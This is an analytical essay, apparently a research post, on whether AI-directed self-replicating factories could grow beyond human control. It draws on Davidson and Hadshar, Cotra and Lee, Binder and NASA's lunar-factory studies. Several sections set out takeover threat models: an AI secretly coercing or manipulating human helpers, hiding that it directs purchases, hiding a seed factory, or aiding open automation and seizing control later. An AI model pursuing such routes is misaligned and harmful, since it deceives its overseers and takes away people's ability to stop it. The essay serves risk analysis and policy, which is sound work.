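Davidson and Hadshar think AI could eventually make molecular machines practical. Their paper for Forethought describes three stages of industrial growth, beginning with AI-directed human workers, followed by fully automated factories and then nanotechnology. Their main reason is that small things replicate faster than large ones. Some bacteria can double in hours and fruit flies in days, while larger animals such as rats take weeks. Smaller objects also have more surface for their weight, so they can absorb materials faster. Engineers who wanted faster growth would therefore have a reason to keep shrinking their machines.

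To rebuild an economy, the machines would have to do much more than copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI systems could send the machines instructions, or that the machines could switch from replicating to building larger machines under certain conditions. Davidson and Hadshar treat fruit flies and rats as better guides than bacteria, because animals with brains can behave in more complicated ways.

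They also estimate how fast replication might become before it reached the Earth's limits. If humanoid robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, at 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them, about a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. If the learning curves they use for robot costs held up to that number, the doubling time would fall from a year to between a few days and less than a second, though the shortest of these times is obviously impossible.

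None of this answers Smalley's objection. Fruit flies show that small replicators can be fast, but they rely on the water-based chemistry that Smalley already accepted. Drexler described molecular manufacturing as mainly a systems engineering problem, in which many parts have to work together. If Drexler is right, AI that could design and test millions of parts in simulation might greatly shorten the work. If Smalley is right that very few of the necessary reactions work, AI could only help researchers discover this sooner.

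## Runaway replication by AI-directed factories

Factories made of ordinary machines would need none of the new chemistry that grey goo depends on. They would also grow much more slowly and be far easier to see. People who worry about them usually have one of three situations in mind:

- overproduction, in which a factory makes more copies than its owner wanted because of a bad instruction or a failed limit;
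- takeover, in which an AI builds or seizes industry for aims that its makers reject, and keeps them from stopping it;
- a race, in which countries or companies keep expanding because none of them dares to stop first.

Overproduction is the oldest of these worries. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* discusses a 1956 idea for artificial plants that would copy themselves and extract minerals from the sea, and warns that plants designed to collect gold would soon make it nearly worthless. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* mentions robots that copy themselves more often than anyone wants. This has already happened with software, in the case of Robert Morris's 1988 worm. He programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, but to install another copy one time in seven even if it did. Copies accumulated and slowed computers to a crawl.

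Davidson and Hadshar argue in a Forethought paper that faster industrial growth would let a hostile AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve controlling new factories and machines. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins, quoted by Science News Explores, doubts that self-replicating robots will take over the world soon and says the idea "doesn't keep me up at night".

Binder makes the main argument about a race. Calling a race "runaway" stretches the word, since each owner can still stop its own factories. But no owner can stop everyone else's, so the total keeps growing even if most owners would prefer it not to.

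In the well-known story of the paperclip maximiser, an AI turns the whole planet into paperclips. The story is about takeover rather than overproduction, because an AI that let its owner switch it off would only waste some steel.

### What a runaway would need

Replication becomes unstoppable only if several things are true at once, and each situation needs a different combination.

| Condition | Overproduction | Takeover | Race |
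|---|---|---|---|
| AI can direct all the work | Most of it | Yes, though people could carry out some of it at first | Most of it |
| The factories can make or buy every part | Buying is enough | Buying at first, making later | Buying is enough |
| Growth outpaces the response | Yes | Yes, unless the AI can hide or resist | It only has to outpace negotiations |
| Growth escapes notice, or nobody can stop it | It has to escape notice | Yes | Everyone can see it, but nobody can stop the others |

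Overproduction fails most easily on the last condition. A factory that makes too many copies also uses too much electricity and orders too many parts, which somebody has to pay for. An owner who noticed could turn it off. An accident could do a lot of damage if the factory were remote and unmonitored, or if it copied itself very quickly, but otherwise it would probably only cost the owner money.

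### Whether AI could do without people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone to forecast. Cotra uses the term for a population of AI systems that, together with the chips, robots, mines and power stations supporting it, could keep making more copies of itself even if every person died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that such a population will exist within ten years, and that it might exist within five.

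In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might stop needing humans. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Their main disagreement is about physical work. Lee once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they hadn't, although the hardware worked. Robots also have to be cheap to repair, and one whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth buying. Workers know many things that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

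Cotra thinks robots are held back more by poor control than by poor bodies, so better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Companies would have a strong reason to train AI on chip workers' unwritten knowledge, because they could then build chip plants faster. If an unexpected task came up, a capable AI could do it badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee's examples are good evidence that robots spread more slowly than their makers expect. But delivering lunches is not very profitable, and a government in an arms race might accept robots that broke down every week if other robots could fix them.

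AI could also direct an industry long before robots could do all its work. Lee agrees that an AI could run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as they were told, and that this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them. Lee doesn't think people would put up with this, and hopes they wouldn't. But an ordinary employer would only need people who were willing to take a job.

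### Buying parts and hiring helpers

Hod Lipson, who built the Molecubes, argues that runaway replication isn't a concern for robots whose parts people have to make. This is clearly true of MIT's lattice robots, which stop when they run out of blocks. It also holds for machines that need vitamin parts, which they can't make themselves, because supplying those parts at a fixed rate eventually turns exponential growth into linear growth.

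But a supplier limits growth only by refusing to sell more. Suppose each copy of a 100-ton factory needs 4 tons of purchased parts at $1,000 per kilogram, or $4 million in total. If the number of factories started at one and doubled every year, the parts for the eleventh year's copies would cost about $4.1 billion. An AI could hardly hide purchases on that scale, but it might not have to, because suppliers are used to fast-growing manufacturers and would see nothing strange in one that paid its bills. The AI would only have to hide that it was making the decisions, or what it planned to do later.

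The AI would also have to earn the money by having its factories make things people want. That would slow replication, because machines that are making goods for sale can't make more machines at the same time. Lipson's objection therefore works well against a simple machine that copies itself by accident, but not against an AI that runs a profitable business.

Cotra adds that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret. How practical this is depends on how many people they would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. Lee thinks the number will stay high because the tasks that still need people are scattered. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone has to be there.

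The danger Cotra and Lee discuss would be very different if the AI systems needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, because a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough. Reducing the number of people needed from 10 million to 1,000 would take about 13 halvings. If the AI population doubled during each halving, the number of people needed per AI system would have to fall by three-quarters each time.

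Most of these people would not need to know what they were helping with. A miner who digs quartz for chips does not know who will use the chips. Dependence on millions of people is therefore a safeguard only if those people would find out that something was wrong and could agree to stop work.

### How small a self-sufficient industry could be

No study has established how large an AI-run industry would have to be to supply itself. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

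The smallest proposed factories are for the Moon. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) suggests landing a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it copies itself. This makes the launch cheaper but saves little time, since growing tenfold takes about three doublings. None of the lunar designs has a complete parts list, so their stated masses are targets rather than estimates of what self-sufficiency requires.

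Cotra's guess about the number of people suggests a much larger minimum. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* values the equipment and buildings in the United States at roughly $50 trillion, or about $300,000 per worker. If AI needed 10 million robots, each with that much equipment, its industry would be worth about $3 trillion. A 100-ton seed would be worth about $10 million if its machinery cost $100 per kilogram. The seed would have to grow by a factor of 300,000, or double about 18 times, to reach $3 trillion.

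Both figures are very rough, and the real minimum could lie anywhere between them. An AI might hide a $10 million workshop, but if self-sufficiency requires an industry worth trillions of dollars, the AI could not achieve it in secret.

Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI, from mines to data centres, and record what people and robots do at each step. Repeating the survey every year would show how quickly the number of people AI depends on is falling. This would be more useful than another forecast, because the current number is only a guess and Cotra and Lee disagree about how fast it will shrink.

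### Growth from a 100-ton seed

The table shows what would happen if NASA's lunar seed kept doubling and the power and area it needs grew in proportion.

| Doublings | Mass | Power | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tons | 1.7 MW | 0.01 km² |
| 6 | 6,400 tons | 109 MW | 0.7 km² |
| 10 | 102,400 tons | 1.7 GW | 12 km² |
| 20 | 105 million tons | 1.8 TW | 12,000 km² |
| 24 | 1.7 billion tons | 29 TW | 190,000 km² |

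After ten doublings, the factories would need as much power as a large power station produces. After 24, they would weigh almost as much as the 1.9 billion tons of steel the world makes in a year. They would use about 1.5 times as much power as humanity does now and cover about four-fifths of the area of the United Kingdom. If they ran on solar panels on Earth, the panels alone would take up almost four times as much land as the table shows.

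Twenty-four doublings take 24 years at one a year, and less than six months at one a week. Freitas and Zachary also describe a faster schedule, in which all existing factories work together on each new one. The first copy takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third, and so on. The factories would then reach 1.7 billion tons in about 17 years instead of 24. Taken literally, this schedule would eventually require almost 17 million factories to contribute six grams each to the next one. But growth could come close to this speed if each new machine started work before the rest of its factory was finished.

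Copying errors could slow the factories. In Kowald's model, each copy takes longer than the last, and the delays grow sharply as quality nears the level at which replication stops. If the first copy took one year, 24 generations would take about 54 years. An AI could avoid most of this delay by inspecting parts and keeping its measuring instruments accurate. This might be harder in a secret factory, because sending instruments to an outside laboratory for checking would carry some risk of discovery.

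To copy itself in a week instead of a year, at the same energy per ton, NASA's seed would need almost 90 megawatts from the start. After ten doublings, the seed and its copies would together need about 91 gigawatts, well above Germany's average electricity use. Faster replication leaves people less time to respond, but its power demand also makes it harder to hide, unless the machines need much less energy per ton.

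Davidson and Hadshar expect doubling times of days or weeks only near the limits of technology, after industry has already grown enormously. A small secret seed could start at that speed only if someone else had already developed the technology or if an AI could design it almost entirely in simulation.

### How quickly people would have to respond

An industry with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in the time t that people take to stop it. The table shows this growth for several response times.

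| Doubling time | One week to respond | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 6% | 41% |
| One month | 17% | 2-fold | 64-fold |
| One week | 2-fold | 20-fold | 67-million-fold |

In the last case, the industry would run out of something long before the six months were over.

Suppose the local grid company first becomes suspicious when the factories use 109 megawatts, about as much as 90,000 American homes. By then the factories have doubled six times, and after 18 more doublings they would weigh as much as a year's steel production. People would have 18 years to investigate if the factories doubled once a year, but only about four months if they doubled once a week.

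Governments can be slow even when they know about a problem. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, but took until November 2026 to restrict renting the same chips abroad. An industry that doubled every year would have grown 16-fold in that time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that technology could speed up tenfold while human decision-making stays at its current pace. It compares this to living through the last century with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. It quotes Robert F. Kennedy's view that his brother's government would have made a much riskier decision in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had only 24 hours. AI advisers might help people decide faster, but they would be little help if people suspected them of being part of the problem.

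The premise that growth outpaces the response is therefore weak for a single factory that doubles every year. It is much stronger if doubling times fall to a month or less, or if the people who could stop the growth profit from it.

### A secret seed or an open industry

An AI that secretly built a seed would start far behind an economy that people automated openly. A $10 million seed would have to double a little more than 22 times to match the $50 trillion of equipment and buildings that the United States already has.

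*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* projects that if AI could do all human work, an openly automated American economy would have about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight, with plants running day and night. Two hundred million robots of 70 kg each would weigh 14 million tons. A secret 100-ton seed that doubled every year would reach only 25,600 tons in the same eight years.

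An AI with aims of its own would therefore have little reason to build a secret seed if people were automating the economy anyway. It could help them and take control later. Owners and governments would willingly supply rare parts and electricity, so it would not need to search for the parts or hide its electricity use. Takeover would then depend on whether people could regain control of the industry they had built.

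Shutting down AI-directed factories could be hard even if the AI never used force. Suppose automated factories produce 5% of a country's output. Shutting them down would cause a bad recession. If they doubled every year while everything else stayed the same, they would produce half of the total about four years later. Shutting them down then would leave people without many of the goods they relied on, so the government might no longer be willing to turn off the power, even though it still could.

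Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks, and argues that we should have safeguards in place well before AI is self-sufficient. Lee's forecast is somewhat reassuring, because if people still repaired the robots and worked in the mines, they could refuse to do so. But they would have to act together and defy whoever was paying them.

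If the industry grows openly, people can see it growing and insist on keeping control of the power supply and the data centres while it is still small. They could not do this with a factory that nobody knew about.

### Why competition makes restraint difficult

Binder argues that regulation could slow automated industry but would have great difficulty stopping it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in the next state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI. Binder argues that the temptation would never go away, because any country that allowed the robots would be far richer within a few years, and that some country would therefore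 allow them.

The military stakes make this worse, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outproduce the rest of the world combined. A country that started with a quarter of world output and doubled its production every year would do so in about 19 months if the others stood still.

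Citizens who wanted their own government to stop might also have less influence than they do now. Binder points out that governments have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its income and weapons from machines would no longer need them for this and could ignore them, much as rulers with large oil revenues can.

Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubt that anyone would want so much growth. One asks who would buy a car every other day. Another replies that arms races and attempts to remake the world to fit an ideology have no natural limit. The first answers that these are special cases, not a normal extension of today's economy. The objection is fair for consumer goods, although demand for them could also last for some time. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the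 world's present output.

How much a country would lose by holding back depends on how much of its output it still reinvested. In the model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, reinvesting more than about 70% of output during the transition brings no further benefit, because factories that make machines can expand only so fast. If new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy production reaches four times its present level after 6.0 years at 70% reinvestment, 6.6 years at 50%, and 8.5 years at 30%.

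A country could therefore spend half its output on its people and fall only about seven months behind in the early years. The gap would widen later. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months and grow 8-fold in five years, while one that doubled every year would grow 32-fold. Binder's argument is strong against giving up automated industry altogether but much weaker against moderate restraint at the start.

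### The case for agreed limits

A country unwilling to stop alone might stop if others did too. NASA's team thought that self-copying plants in the sea would need international controls, with a separate harvesting area for each country. It also retold a story by Freeman Dyson in which Congress argues bitterly over a desert machine that builds copies of itself from rock and generates electricity. Congress allows the machine to multiply on condition that each copy keeps a record of the original landscape and restores it if people abandon the site. Such a law could protect American deserts but would not bind other countries.

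The most detailed recent proposal would limit AI rather than factories. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI built with current methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that many people have called for such a ban.

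If the halt came before AI could direct a whole industry, it would remove the first condition for all three situations. For as long as it lasted, countries would have to give up the wealth that such AI could create and resist the temptation that Binder describes.

An agreement could instead let countries automate but cap how fast their industry grew. This would work only if inspectors could catch cheating before the cheater gained much from it. An industry that doubles every year grows by 41% in six months, so if inspectors took that long to discover a violation, other countries could probably catch up. An industry that doubles every month grows 64-fold in the same time. Such an agreement would therefore be much easier to keep if governments made it while growth was still slow.

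A country that cheated in secret would also have to start with a small part of its economy, because it could not hide the automation of the whole. If the hidden part produced 0.1% of the country's output, it would need about ten doublings to match the rest. Leaving the agreement would be much faster, but everyone would know about it.

A country that never signed would still need more than six and a half years to match the world's current output if it started at 1% of that output and doubled its production every year. Foreign investors could shorten this by two years if they brought in three times as much industry as the country already had. The countries that had signed would therefore have to control exports of robots and machine tools as well as the factories on their own territory.
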